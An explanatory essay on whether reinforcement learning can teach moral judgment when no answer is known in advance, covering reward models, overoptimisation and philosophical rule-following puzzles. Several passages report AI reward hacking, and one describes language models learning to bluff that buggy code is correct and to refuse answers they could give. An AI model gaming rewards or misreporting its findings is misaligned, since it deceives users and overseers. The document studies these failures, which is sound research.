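# Whether Reinforcement Learning Can Teach Moral Judgment When the Right Answer Is Not Known in Advance

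## How reinforcement learning works and why morality seems to give it no target

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program improves by trial and error. The program tries something, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Nobody shows it the correct behaviour, whereas in supervised learning a program studies examples that a person has already labelled with the right response. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play backgammon and Go and to control robots, and they now use it to train language models, the programs behind chatbots.

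In a game, the score can be based on who won, which the rules determine. In a moral case that nobody has faced before, it is much less clear what the score could be based on, so one might conclude that reinforcement learning cannot teach moral judgment in such cases.

### A robot on a grid

Imagine a robot on a floor divided into a four-by-four grid of squares. Each square has coordinates, column first. The robot starts at (1, 1), and its charger is at (4, 3). At each step, the robot can move one square north, south, east or west.

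The robot's *state* is the information it has about its situation, here just its coordinates. An *action* is one of the four moves. The *reward* is a number the robot receives after each move, 1 if the move brings it to the charger and 0 otherwise. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, and training changes that rule. The *value* of a state is the total reward the robot can expect from there on if it follows its policy. Reward and value often differ. For example, reaching the square next to the charger gives no reward, but that square has a high value because the charger is one move away.

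Designers usually make later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9, each further step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. The shortest route from (1, 1) takes five moves, so the reward at its end is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, at the start. Two wasted moves reduce that to about 0.53. The robot therefore does better on short routes, although the reward itself does not depend on route length.

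One common method, Q-learning, keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every pair of a state s and an action a. The number estimates how much discounted reward will follow if the robot takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each move the program revises the entry for that move:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a) ]

In this formula, r is the reward just received, γ is the discount, s′ is the square where the robot has landed, and max Q(s′, a′) is the largest entry in the table for that square. The term in brackets is the difference between a better-informed estimate and the old one. The learning rate α, set to 0.5 in this example, is the fraction of that difference the program adds to the old estimate in each update.

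All entries start at zero. Suppose the robot happens upon the charger by going north twice and east three times. Nothing changes until the last move, from (3, 3), which earns the reward:

0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.5

On a second pass along the same route, the move from (2, 3) earns no reward, but it leads to a square whose best entry is now 0.5:

0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225

The final move then rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. Further passes continue the pattern.

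| Pass | East from (1, 3) | East from (2, 3) | East from (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After very many | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Information about the charger travels back one square per pass and reaches the start on the fifth. The robot also has to make some random moves, or it might forever repeat the first route it found, even if that route is roundabout. If it keeps trying every action in every square, and the learning rate meets some technical conditions, the table provably settles on the correct values.

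The robot received no reward at (2, 3), but it still improved there by learning from its own table. The table was useful only because the charger had given a reward one step later. If no square had ever given a reward, every entry would have stayed at zero.

The designer never needed to know the route, because a one-line test that compares the robot's coordinates with (4, 3) produces every reward in the example. But the test must be correct. If she types (3, 4) by mistake, the robot will learn to reach the wrong square just as efficiently. A subtler mistake is to reward a chess program for taking pieces, since it may learn to take pieces and lose the game. This is an example of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

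### The same method in language models

Developers train language models on the same principle. The state is the question plus the text written so far, the action is the next fragment of text, and the policy is the network, whose adjustable numbers determine how likely each fragment is. In one widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times and a program scores each answer. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives an example in which four answers to a maths question score 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5. Each answer is weighted by its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores (also 0.5 here), which gives +1 for the two correct answers and −1 for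 the two wrong ones. In mathematics the scores come from comparing each answer with a stored solution, an example of a *verifiable reward*. Such right-or-wrong scoring can teach more than the answers themselves. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model DeepSeek-R1, trained in this way on maths and code, began to check and correct its own work without being instructed to.

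*A Brief Overview* (2026) points out that if all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the learning signal falls to zero. The model would also stay unchanged if a scorer had no idea which of eight answers to a moral question was best and gave them all the same score. If the scorer guessed instead, the model would change in whatever direction the guesses favored.

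### What there is to learn in a moral case

Suppose a company can make a program that speaks on the phone in a dead man's voice. The man's mother has dementia and asks every day when he will call. May his widow let the program call his mother?

Someone who judges this case gives a verdict of yes, no, or only on certain conditions. *Moral judgment* here means such a verdict about what is right or wrong, together with the reasons for it. Psychologists often use the term more narrowly. Malle (2021), for example, defines moral judgments as a person's evaluations in response to the violation of a moral norm. The wider sense fits the widow's question better because she asks it before anyone has violated a norm.

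Two learners can reach the same moral verdict for different reasons. Cushman (2013) gives two reasons for telling a man called George the truth. One is that lying is wrong, and the other is that deceiving George will end up harming him. Two learners who each hold one of these reasons would agree about George, but they may well disagree about the telephone call, where the lie could comfort the person who hears it. If reward depended only on verdicts in cases like George's, both learners would receive the same reward.

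A system might reach a moral verdict without acting on it. *Artificial Morality and Machine Ethics* describes artificial moral agents as systems that can take moral decisions "and act on them", but a language model could write a sound argument against placing the call and then place it when a customer asks. Designers can also reward conduct instead of verdicts. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* proposes an environment of this kind, a small grid like the robot's in which an agent learns to trade monetary profit against fair dealing. In any such grid, something other than the coordinates has to determine how much profit makes up for an unfair deal.

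### The objection in four steps

The telephone case has no counterpart to the charger at (4, 3). The objection that starts from this difference runs as follows.

1. Reinforcement learning improves a learner only through a signal that tracks success.
2. Such a signal requires someone to specify success beforehand.
3. In novel moral cases nobody can specify success beforehand.
4. Therefore reinforcement learning cannot teach judgment in those cases.

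A *novel case* is one that differs from the training cases in one or more ways that may matter morally. The argument's conclusion applies only to novel cases, so a person who accepts it can still think that reinforcement learning teaches a program to condemn ordinary theft.

Premise 1, that improvement needs a signal that tracks success, is hard to reject. The robot with the mistyped coordinates changed its behaviour a great deal but got no better at finding the charger. In *Moral Learning*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2017) writes that "learning is a success term". To have learned something is to have got it right in some respect, so an account of moral learning needs some notion of getting it right. Training can change a program's moral verdicts without teaching it anything about morality.

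The premise doesn't specify, though, in which cases the signal has to be available. Backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ positions. A program that learned the game by reinforcement in the 1990s encountered only a tiny fraction of them, and later programs trained the same way came to outplay the best humans in positions for which they had never received a reward. So a signal in some cases can improve performance in others. But winning at backgammon means the same thing in every position, and it is much less certain that the telephone case shares its standard of success with the cases a learner has already seen.

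Premise 2, that someone must specify success beforehand, matters more because "specify success" can mean several things. The person who scores the learner might have the right answer, a rule for recognising it, or only the ability to assess an answer once it is given, as when people state which of two replies they prefer. In the earlier examples, the maths scorer had the solution on file, while the robot's designer had a test for arrival but no route.

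Not everyone who works on the problem expects a single specification. *Artificial morality* (2005), an early survey of ways to build artificial moral agents, holds that different strategies call for different criteria of success. Railton argues that one can study moral learning without first deciding which moral theory is true, by using criteria that rival theories share: moral thinking should be impartial, general and consistent, should not appeal to special authority, should guide thought and action, and should take account of harm and benefit to those affected. He compares this with science, where people with competing theories still agree that like cases should be treated alike and that others must be able to examine the evidence. These criteria would rule out a verdict on the telephone call that changed with the colour of the mother's hair. But a carefully reasoned answer of either yes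 or no could meet them, so the criteria alone do not provide a score that separates the two.

In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, the computer scientists Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) give several reasons for premise 3, that nobody can specify success in novel moral cases. They observe that ordinary machine learning relies on measurable objectives and on examples with known answers. But the moral assessment of an action varies with who gives the feedback, when they give it and the context. Moral preferences also have many dimensions and are hard to describe precisely, so clearly labelled data is often impossible to obtain. These preferences must also apply across a wide variety of situations.

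Some of these grounds support the premise better than others. When assessors disagree, a label depends on who supplies it, but a correct label may still exist. The difficulty of describing a preference precisely may be a practical problem that better methods could reduce. The need to cover many situations comes closest to the problem of novelty, because no set of labelled cases includes every future case. Tennant and colleagues make a much weaker claim than the conclusion in step 4. They call moral alignment "methodologically more challenging" than training for a single task and recommend combining learning with explicit moral principles.

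Answering premise 3 by using intuitions from familiar cases to score new ones calls for caution. Greene (2017) argues that intuitions people acquire through experience reflect the usual connections between actions and their consequences, so they may give "the right answers to the wrong questions" when a case cuts or reverses those connections. Lies, for instance, often do their damage when the deceived person finds out, but the mother in the telephone case may never find out, or may forget within the hour. However strong the feeling that the call is wrong, it might be a habit carried over from other lies, or it might be a response to something that matters even if she never knows.

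The conclusion follows only if "specify success" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. Suppose that training requires only a test for recognising a good answer, and that novel cases lack only an answer prepared in advance. Both premises would then be true, each in its own sense, but the conclusion would not follow. A defender of the objection has to show that novel moral cases lack what training actually requires.

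### Two checks the learner might use by itself

If no one can score a new case, the learner might find its own substitute for the score. Animals learning their way around a place use what they already know and what happens when they act. In experiments that Railton reviews, the brain activity of resting rats traced shortcuts they had never taken through a maze, apparently built from what they knew of its layout. A rat that chose one arm of the maze and did not hear the food tray open could also turn back and try the other arm.

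A moral learner's counterpart to the rat's map is its *existing knowledge*, the judgments and principles it already holds. A verdict on the telephone call can fit or clash with what the learner accepts about lying, consent and the care of people with dementia. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2017) build this kind of check into their model of how children acquire morality. The child in the model adjusts its values partly toward those of other people and partly to make its moral theory consistent with its own attachments and feelings. What it learns extends to people and situations it has never encountered.

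The other check is *how the learner's actions affect others*. If the program places the call, the mother may grow calm, or she may become frightened and ask why her son will not visit. Lockwood, Klein-Flugge and Crockett (2020) describe how adults face a similar task in ordinary life. They learned as children that it is wrong to harm others, but in an unfamiliar setting they still have to find out which actions avoid harm.

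## Whether the learner needs the answer, a criterion or only a judge

According to premise 2 of the objection, a training signal requires someone to specify success beforehand. Whether that is true depends on the kind of feedback the learner needs. *Instructive* feedback gives the right action, whatever the learner did. *Evaluative* feedback grades the action the learner took, without showing whether another would have been better. A nurse gives instructive feedback if she tells the company's program that it should refuse to call the mother, and evaluative feedback if she rates the program's answer six out of ten.

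Supervised learning uses instructive feedback, which gives the right action, while reinforcement learning uses evaluative feedback, which scores the action taken. Premise 2 is therefore false if it means that someone must supply the right action. However, the learner has to search for good answers. A score of six does not show whether another answer would earn a nine, so the program has to try others, and the nurse can reward a nine-point answer only if the program produces one.

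Someone or something still has to grade the learner's output, and how much the grader must know in advance varies a lot from task to task.

### A charger, a game of Go and a backflip

The designer of the robot on the grid had a *criterion*, a rule for recognising success, because she knew the charger's coordinates. She could also have worked out the *answer*, a five-move route, by hand. Her example therefore doesn't show that a learner can learn something its trainer doesn't know.

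Go shows that a learner can do without the right answers if it has a criterion for success. The rules determine who has won, but in most positions nobody knows the best move. AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), started from random play and knew only the rules. Within 24 hours of playing against itself, it had reached a superhuman level in Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and had beaten a world-champion program in each. No human teacher could have labelled the right moves at that level. The result of each game was enough, because training could use it to grade the moves that had led there. The criterion also covers every finished game, however unusual its positions. Moral cases, by contrast, have no scoring rule that everyone accepts.

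For some tasks nobody can write down even a criterion. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, but it was unclear how to write a reward for that by hand. Instead, a person acted as a *judge*, someone able to assess a performance after seeing it, by watching pairs of one- to two-second video clips and choosing the better clip in each pair. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

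Three processes ran at once in this experiment. The robot acted and adjusted its policy to earn more predicted reward. The system picked pairs of clips from the robot's recent behaviour and sent them to the person. A *reward model*, a separate network, learned to predict the person's choices and supplied the reward. The reward model was necessary because a robot of this kind needs far more grades than a person has time to give. In the main experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the learner's activity.

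Christiano and colleagues also ran the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the learner and used only to measure its progress. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on Atari video games were more mixed. In Qbert, the learner failed to clear the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

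The people who judged the backflips already knew what a backflip looks like, and a short clip contained everything they needed. The nurse may not know which of two answers about the telephone call is better, and she can't tell from either one how the mother would react. So the backflip experiment refutes the claim that someone must be able to write down in advance what counts as success, but it doesn't show that every novel case has a competent judge.

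### Turning comparisons into a reward

A choice between two clips is not yet a number. To get one, Christiano and colleagues used a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives two answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the Bradley-Terry formula predicts how likely a person is to prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

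Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 differ by 1, so the chance that the person prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. A video clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards over all its steps.

Training uses people's choices to set the scores. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if she picks B. Training changes the scores to reduce this penalty, widening the gap between A and B a little in the first case and narrowing it more strongly in the second. Over many comparisons, the scores come to fit people's choices as well as the network allows.

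The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 5.2 and 4.2 would also give 73%. The formula therefore can't show whether either answer is acceptable. If both replies to the widow are bad, the less bad one still gets the higher score. The 73% could also describe either one person who is wavering or 100 people of whom 73 prefer A, and the difference matters if moral teachers disagree. Christiano and colleagues allowed for plain mistakes by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time, which would lower the 73% to about 71%.

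### The signal must be right where the learner is going

A weaker version of premise 2 still holds. The reward signal must favour better answers over worse ones among those the learner comes to produce, though nobody has to specify success beforehand. A judge may do this well in familiar cases and badly in novel ones, and a single accuracy figure can hide the difference.

Suppose a judge tries to pick the better answer in each of 100 pairs of answers to moral questions. The judge is right on 95% of the 80 pairs that concern familiar cases and 30% of the 20 that concern novel cases.

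| Cases | Pairs | Judge picks the better answer | Judge picks the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Novel | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| All | 100 | 82 | 18 |

Despite the judge's overall score of 82%, reinforcement learning would make the worse answers to novel questions more likely. If the preferred answer earns 1 and the other earns 0, the better answer to a novel question earns 0.3 on average and the worse one earns 0.7. Tossing a coin in the novel cases would work better. It would be right on about 10 of the 20 pairs, raising the overall score to 86%, and on average it would push the learner in neither direction.

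The 82% also depends on the mix of cases. If 80 of the 100 pairs were novel and 20 familiar, the same judge would be right on 19 familiar pairs and 24 novel ones, or 43% in all.

Training can itself change the mix of answers being judged, because the learner moves toward whatever answers score highest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons people made while training concentrates on answers that the model greatly overrates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model can be highly accurate on comparisons kept back for testing and still fail systematically on a subgroup of questions.

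Christiano and colleagues saw this happen in the video game Pong. A program that knew the game's true reward made the comparisons in place of a person. When the program made all its comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of what the game rewards. The learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never tried to score, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The researchers concluded that feedback has to continue throughout training so that it covers the learner's new behaviour. For moral questions, this requires a judge who can assess the learner's new answers as it produces them.

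More recent work has looked for better ways to test a reward before using it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that a reward model's accuracy on one set of questions poorly predicted how well a language model would do after training on a different set. Measures that accounted for how much each kind of error harms training predicted the results better. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robots that follow instructions such as opening a particular drawer. One reward model recognised the task but not which object the instruction named, so a robot could earn reward by doing the right thing to the wrong object. Neither the reward model's overall accuracy nor the robot's success rate shows whether a robot has learned to do this. *CriticHack* recommends testing reward models on such near misses and measuring outcomes independently of the reward. A judge of moral answers might similarly reward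 a kind tone regardless of whether anyone had asked for the mother's consent.

### Pushing a reward model too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a learner gets better at satisfying an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human comparisons would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, then trained language models to score well with the proxies.

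At first the proxy score and the gold score rose together. Later the gold score fell while the proxy score went on rising, a pattern that Gao and colleagues call *overoptimisation*. In their reinforcement learning runs, the gold score R followed this curve:

R = d × (α − β × log d)

The quantity d measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before training. It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.5, the gold score would peak at 1.36 when d reached about 2.7. It would fall back to zero when d reached about 7.4, and further training would leave the model worse than when it started.

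Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues also tried a common precaution, a penalty for moving away from the original model. In their set-up it had about the same effect as stopping training early, though they caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

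The researchers knew where the peak was only because they had the gold score. A company training a program on cases like the widow's would have just the proxy score, which keeps rising after the answers start getting worse.

Overoptimisation has since appeared with other kinds of reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Written criteria do not prevent it either. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria a good answer should meet. On medical questions unlike those used in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

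Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support at all. They proved an upper limit for a simplified model of training:

improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K limits how far the policy may move from its starting point, σ is the spread in the quality of answers, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Because M appears inside a logarithm, extra comparisons soon raise the limit only slightly. If K is large and pM is 1,000, the limit is 3.9σ, and a thousand times as many comparisons would raise it only to 5.4σ.

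The fraction p matters more for novel cases. With 100,000 comparisons, a p of one in a hundred gives the 3.9σ limit above. If p is one in ten million, the limit drops to 0.2σ, because people have almost certainly never compared any of the answers that matter.

This result depends on the strong assumption that the quality of one answer tells you nothing about the quality of another. Real reward models generalise between similar answers. When Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 questions absent from the training data, more comparisons still produced better answers, and the improvement closely followed the predicted curve. As in the earlier study, they used a large reward model in place of people. Also, a question that is absent from the training data may not raise a new moral issue.

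A reward can also stay accurate while the learner changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a small language model learned from a judge that estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers examined 25,600 answers per training run and found that the average reward never exceeded the share of correct answers. The gap between the two did not grow, so overoptimisation is not inevitable. The researchers could establish this because they had an answer key that the judge had never seen. The key was an *independent check*, a test that does not rely on the judgment being tested. A judge of novel moral cases might be equally reliable, but nobody could tell without such a check, and the problem is worse if the learner supplies its own reward.

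### What a correct answer key can teach

Even a correct answer key doesn't guarantee that a model learns what its designers intended, because they also have to choose the score for each kind of response. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small language model on school mathematics problems. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points. Before training, the model's answers were right 70.1% of the time, so answering earned 0.701 − 0.299λ points on average. If λ is greater than about 2.3, that average is negative and saying "I don't know" scores higher.

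The payoff ratios that Bottman and Oblomkov report correspond to penalties of about 3 and 9. At the higher penalty, both training runs ended with the model answering at most 3% of the test problems, although it could solve most of them at the start. At the lower penalty, the model kept answering. The key graded every answer correctly throughout, and the failure came from the size of the penalty for a mistake.

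In another task, a checker tested only one of the two possible verdicts. The model read a short computer program and had to say whether it was correct or buggy. If it said "buggy", it also had to give an input on which the program failed, and the checker confirmed the failure. If it said "correct", it received the reward without a check, to imitate the common situation in which tests miss a bug. The model was therefore always rewarded for calling a buggy program correct.

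Let b be the reward for answering "correct", r the reward for a working counterexample, and p the chance that the model's counterexample works. On a buggy program, an honest attempt gets an average reward of p × r, and a bluff gets b. One of the models had a p of 0.735. With r at 1 and b at 0.8, it would average 0.735 for honest attempts and get 0.8 for bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this comparison in seven conditions that covered code, logic puzzles and the mathematics problems. Whenever honest attempts had the higher average reward at the start of training, the model did not end up bluffing habitually, although it sometimes bluffed more for a while first.

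When bluffing earned slightly more reward at the start, honesty sometimes recovered, because the model got better at honest attempts before it gave them up. To test that explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the same average rate as the checker did initially. They ran nine matched pairs of training runs in which bluffing had the advantage. The model ended up bluffing nearly always in all nine lottery runs, but it was mostly honest by the end of five of the nine checker runs. This is good evidence for premise 1, that improvement needs a signal that tracks success, because only the checker gave more reward as the model improved.

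Raising the reward for honest verdicts helped only up to a point. When the expected reward for an honest attempt was three times the reward for a bluff, two code models began to report bugs that weren't there. They recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, compared with 80% and 74% before training. What they learned from buggy programs had affected their verdicts on correct ones. A judge's errors on novel moral cases could likewise affect verdicts on familiar cases, and good training on familiar cases could improve verdicts on novel ones.

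Bottman and Oblomkov also examined the internal activity of ten models that had learned to bluff on logic puzzles. Before training, they had fitted a simple classifier to predict from this activity whether a puzzle's conclusion followed from its premises. After training, the same classifier could still distinguish the two kinds of puzzle. Training had changed the models' verdicts without removing the information needed for the right ones.

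These were small models working on short, artificial problems, but moral training could easily reward answers in a similar way. Suppose graders always give a middling score to the reply that the question is difficult and the family should seek advice, and heavily penalise any definite verdict they consider wrong. The program may then learn to give the widow that reply even when it could have helped her decide. This could happen even if the graders judge every definite verdict correctly.

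## What it takes to extend moral judgment to a new case

Even if graders judge every familiar case correctly and choose sensible penalties, the learner still has to extend those judgments to cases that nobody has graded. How hard that is depends on how the new cases differ from the graded ones.

### Four kinds of novelty

A program that has learned not to lie to customers about refunds may next have to answer a question about a delivery date. This is a *new instance of a familiar kind*. The product and the sum of money have changed, but neither matters morally, so the program only has to recognise that a false answer would be another lie told for profit.

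A *new combination of familiar considerations* is harder. The program may have been trained on cases involving comforting lies, patients who cannot consent, and relatives who decide for a patient, but never on one that combines all three, as the telephone call does. The mother's inability to consent might make the lie worse, because she cannot object to it, or more acceptable, because the truth would only give her fresh grief every day.

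Some cases involve a *new kind of being or stake*. The widow's request raises the question of whether a dead man has any say over how his voice is used. If every training case about privacy concerned living people, the learner has no verdicts on whether the wishes of the dead count, or how much.

Finally, some cases *call for revising a principle*. Suppose all the training verdicts fit the principle that one must never deceive a person for her own comfort. If the widow may place the call, the principle is wrong as it stands, and perhaps some of the training verdicts are too. A learner rewarded for agreeing with earlier verdicts would then lose reward for getting this case right.

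Sorting a case into one of these kinds takes moral judgment. People who think the dead have no claims will see the telephone call as a new combination of familiar considerations, while others will see a new stake in it. A developer therefore can't measure how novel a case is just by comparing its wording with the training data.

### Two rules that fit every past case

Suppose a program learns from 50 cases in which someone broke a promise. In 30 of them, breaking the promise prevented harm, and the promisee (the person who had received the promise) would have agreed to release the other person from it if they could have been reached. The graders called breaking the promise permissible in all 30. In one, Ana had promised to drive Ben to the station but took an injured cyclist to hospital instead. She couldn't reach Ben, but he would have released her from the promise. In the other 20 cases,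 breaking the promise prevented no harm, the promisee would have objected, and the graders called it wrong.

At least two rules fit these verdicts. Under the *harm rule*, a person may break a promise if that prevents harm. Under the *release rule*, she may break it if the promisee would release her. In the new case, Ana does reach Ben by phone, and he refuses to release her because he would miss a job interview.

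| Cases | Prevents harm | Promisee would agree | Harm rule | Release rule | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 training cases | Yes | Yes | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| 20 training cases | No | No | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| New case | Yes | No | Permissible | Wrong | No verdict yet |

A learner that followed either rule would earn the full reward in all 50 training cases, so the reward does not favour either one. Testing the learner on a thousand more cases of the same two types would not show which rule it had learned.

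If a case has five yes-or-no features, there are 32 types of case. A rule either permits or forbids the act in each type, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. Suppose graders have given verdicts on 20 of the types. The other 12 can each go either way, so 2¹², or 4,096, rules still fit those verdicts. For any one of those 12 types, exactly half of the remaining rules permit the act and half forbid it. A verdict on one more type halves the number of remaining rules, but they still split evenly on each of the other 11 types.

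Learners do generalise, so they must favour some rules over others for reasons that don't come from the verdicts. Researchers call this preference *inductive bias*. A bias toward simple rules would eliminate most of the 4,096 rules, but the harm rule and the release rule are about equally simple. A network might learn one rather than the other for a reason as trivial as whether harm or consent is easier to detect in the text of a case.

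The graders could separate the two rules with a single verdict on a case like Ben's refusal, but they would have to know the right verdict and notice that harm and release had always gone together.

### Emeralds and addition

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same difficulty for science in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined "grue" to mean green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two statements imply different colours for emeralds first examined later.

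Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on the vocabulary we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". His solution was that people should extend the words they have often used successfully in past predictions, which he called *entrenched*. This would exclude a moral rule about harm on weekdays. But harm and consent are both entrenched in moral thought, so Goodman's solution doesn't settle whether Ana may break her promise. Thoughtful people could defend either answer about Ana, unlike in the case of the emeralds, which nobody seriously expects to turn out blue.

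Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raised a more radical doubt, drawn from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. She works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic claims that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in every other case. All her past sums fit this claim. If she replies that she learned to add by counting two heaps together, the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. She can't appeal to her disposition to answer 125 either, because people are disposed to make mistakes, so what she would answer may differ from what she should answer.

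On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, no fact about the woman by herself settles which rule she was following. Other people say she was adding because her answers agree with theirs. Many philosophers reject this conclusion or doubt that Wittgenstein held it.

Goodman's puzzle is about which rule the evidence supports, and Kripke's is about whether there was a definite rule to find. Both can arise with the graders of the promise cases. The learner may not know which rule the graders were following, or the graders may never have had a definite one because it didn't occur to them that harm and release could vary independently. If they never had one, asking them what they meant by their earlier verdicts wouldn't help. They would have to make a new judgment, and it would still be an open question what made that judgment correct.

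Both puzzles apply equally to colours and arithmetic, which people learn without trouble, so neither shows that morality is unusually hard to teach. But people agree less about morality. Nearly everyone who learns to add gets 125, while people with the same moral upbringing may still disagree about Ben's refusal.

### Whether anyone can write the rule down

If John McDowell is right, designers can't avoid the problem by giving the learner the right moral rule instead of examples, because nobody can write such a rule. He argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that however subtle a set of rules for a kind person's moral outlook is, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically strikes her as wrong, even though she hasn't changed her mind. He took this from Aristotle, who held that generalisations about conduct are true only for the most part.

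McDowell used an example from Wittgenstein to answer the worry that, without a rule, her verdicts might look like a series of unconnected reactions. A pupil who is adding two each time reaches 1,000, continues with 1,004 and 1,008, and believes he is still doing the same thing. A formula can't guarantee that he continues correctly, because he could misread it, whichever one his teacher gave him. People continue the series in the same way because they share training and a sense of which things are alike. McDowell reasoned that if this is enough for rational counting, it can be enough for rational moral judgment too.

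In a later essay, "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), he added that the things a community applies a moral word to may share nothing that an outsider could recognise. Someone who didn't share the community's concerns might then be unable to predict where its members would apply the word next. A program that learned only from descriptions of cases would be in a similar position unless it picked up those concerns.

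Jonathan Dancy developed this line of thought into *moral particularism*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the boldest version holds that there are no defensible moral principles. A more cautious version allows that there may be some but denies that moral thought depends on them. In a passage quoted in PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism*, Dancy supports the view by claiming that a reason in one case may be "no reason at all" in another, or may even count on the other side. That an act would please someone usually counts in its favour, but a torturer's pleasure arguably makes the torture worse. On this view, Ben's refusal might matter because of his interview but count for nothing if he refused out of spite.

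Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against particularism in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). People learn the word "right" from finitely many examples and then apply it to new acts. Two acts can't differ in rightness unless they also differ in some non-moral way, so rightness corresponds to a certain collection of non-moral descriptions, which may be infinitely large. If the acts that fit those descriptions shared no pattern, past examples wouldn't help people judge new ones. Since people do learn the word, they conclude that there must be a pattern and that moral principles are attempts to describe it.

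A particularist can reply that a learner may pick up a pattern nobody can state. Most people can recognise a friend's face after twenty years but could not write instructions that would let a stranger recognise it. Dancy suggested in 1999 that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong this way, without moral rules. Particularists also don't have to treat moral judgment as a mystery. Tsu (2020) points out in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* that both sides agree that people can perceive moral properties but disagree about whether rules are essential to perceiving them.

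The pattern argument makes it likely that there is some regularity to learn where people's verdicts converge. It doesn't show that anyone can state the regularity, or that it extends to cases where people disagree. It also doesn't help us choose between the harm rule and the release rule, because both qualify as patterns. If nobody can state the regularity, reinforcement learning can't use a complete written criterion, but it could still use a competent judge.

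### What a small network learned about killing

Marcello Guarini followed up Dancy's suggestion by training neural networks on simple moral cases. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes an early network that Guarini trained on 22 cases, such as Jack killing Jill to save innocent lives (permissible) or to make money (impermissible). It was fairly good at classifying 38 further cases, but it could become biased for or against one sex if the training cases didn't show Jack and Jill doing exactly the same things. In those examples, who acted was correlated with whether the act was permissible, just as harm was correlated with release in the promise cases. The network also couldn't give a principle or a reason for its verdicts.

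Guarini trained a later network, the Moral Case Classifier, on 59 cases and tested it on 267. The network received each case one phrase at a time, covering who acted, whether that person killed someone or allowed them to die, and the motive or consequence. The target output was 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. This was supervised learning, but a learner trained by reward would also have to extend its verdicts to new cases.

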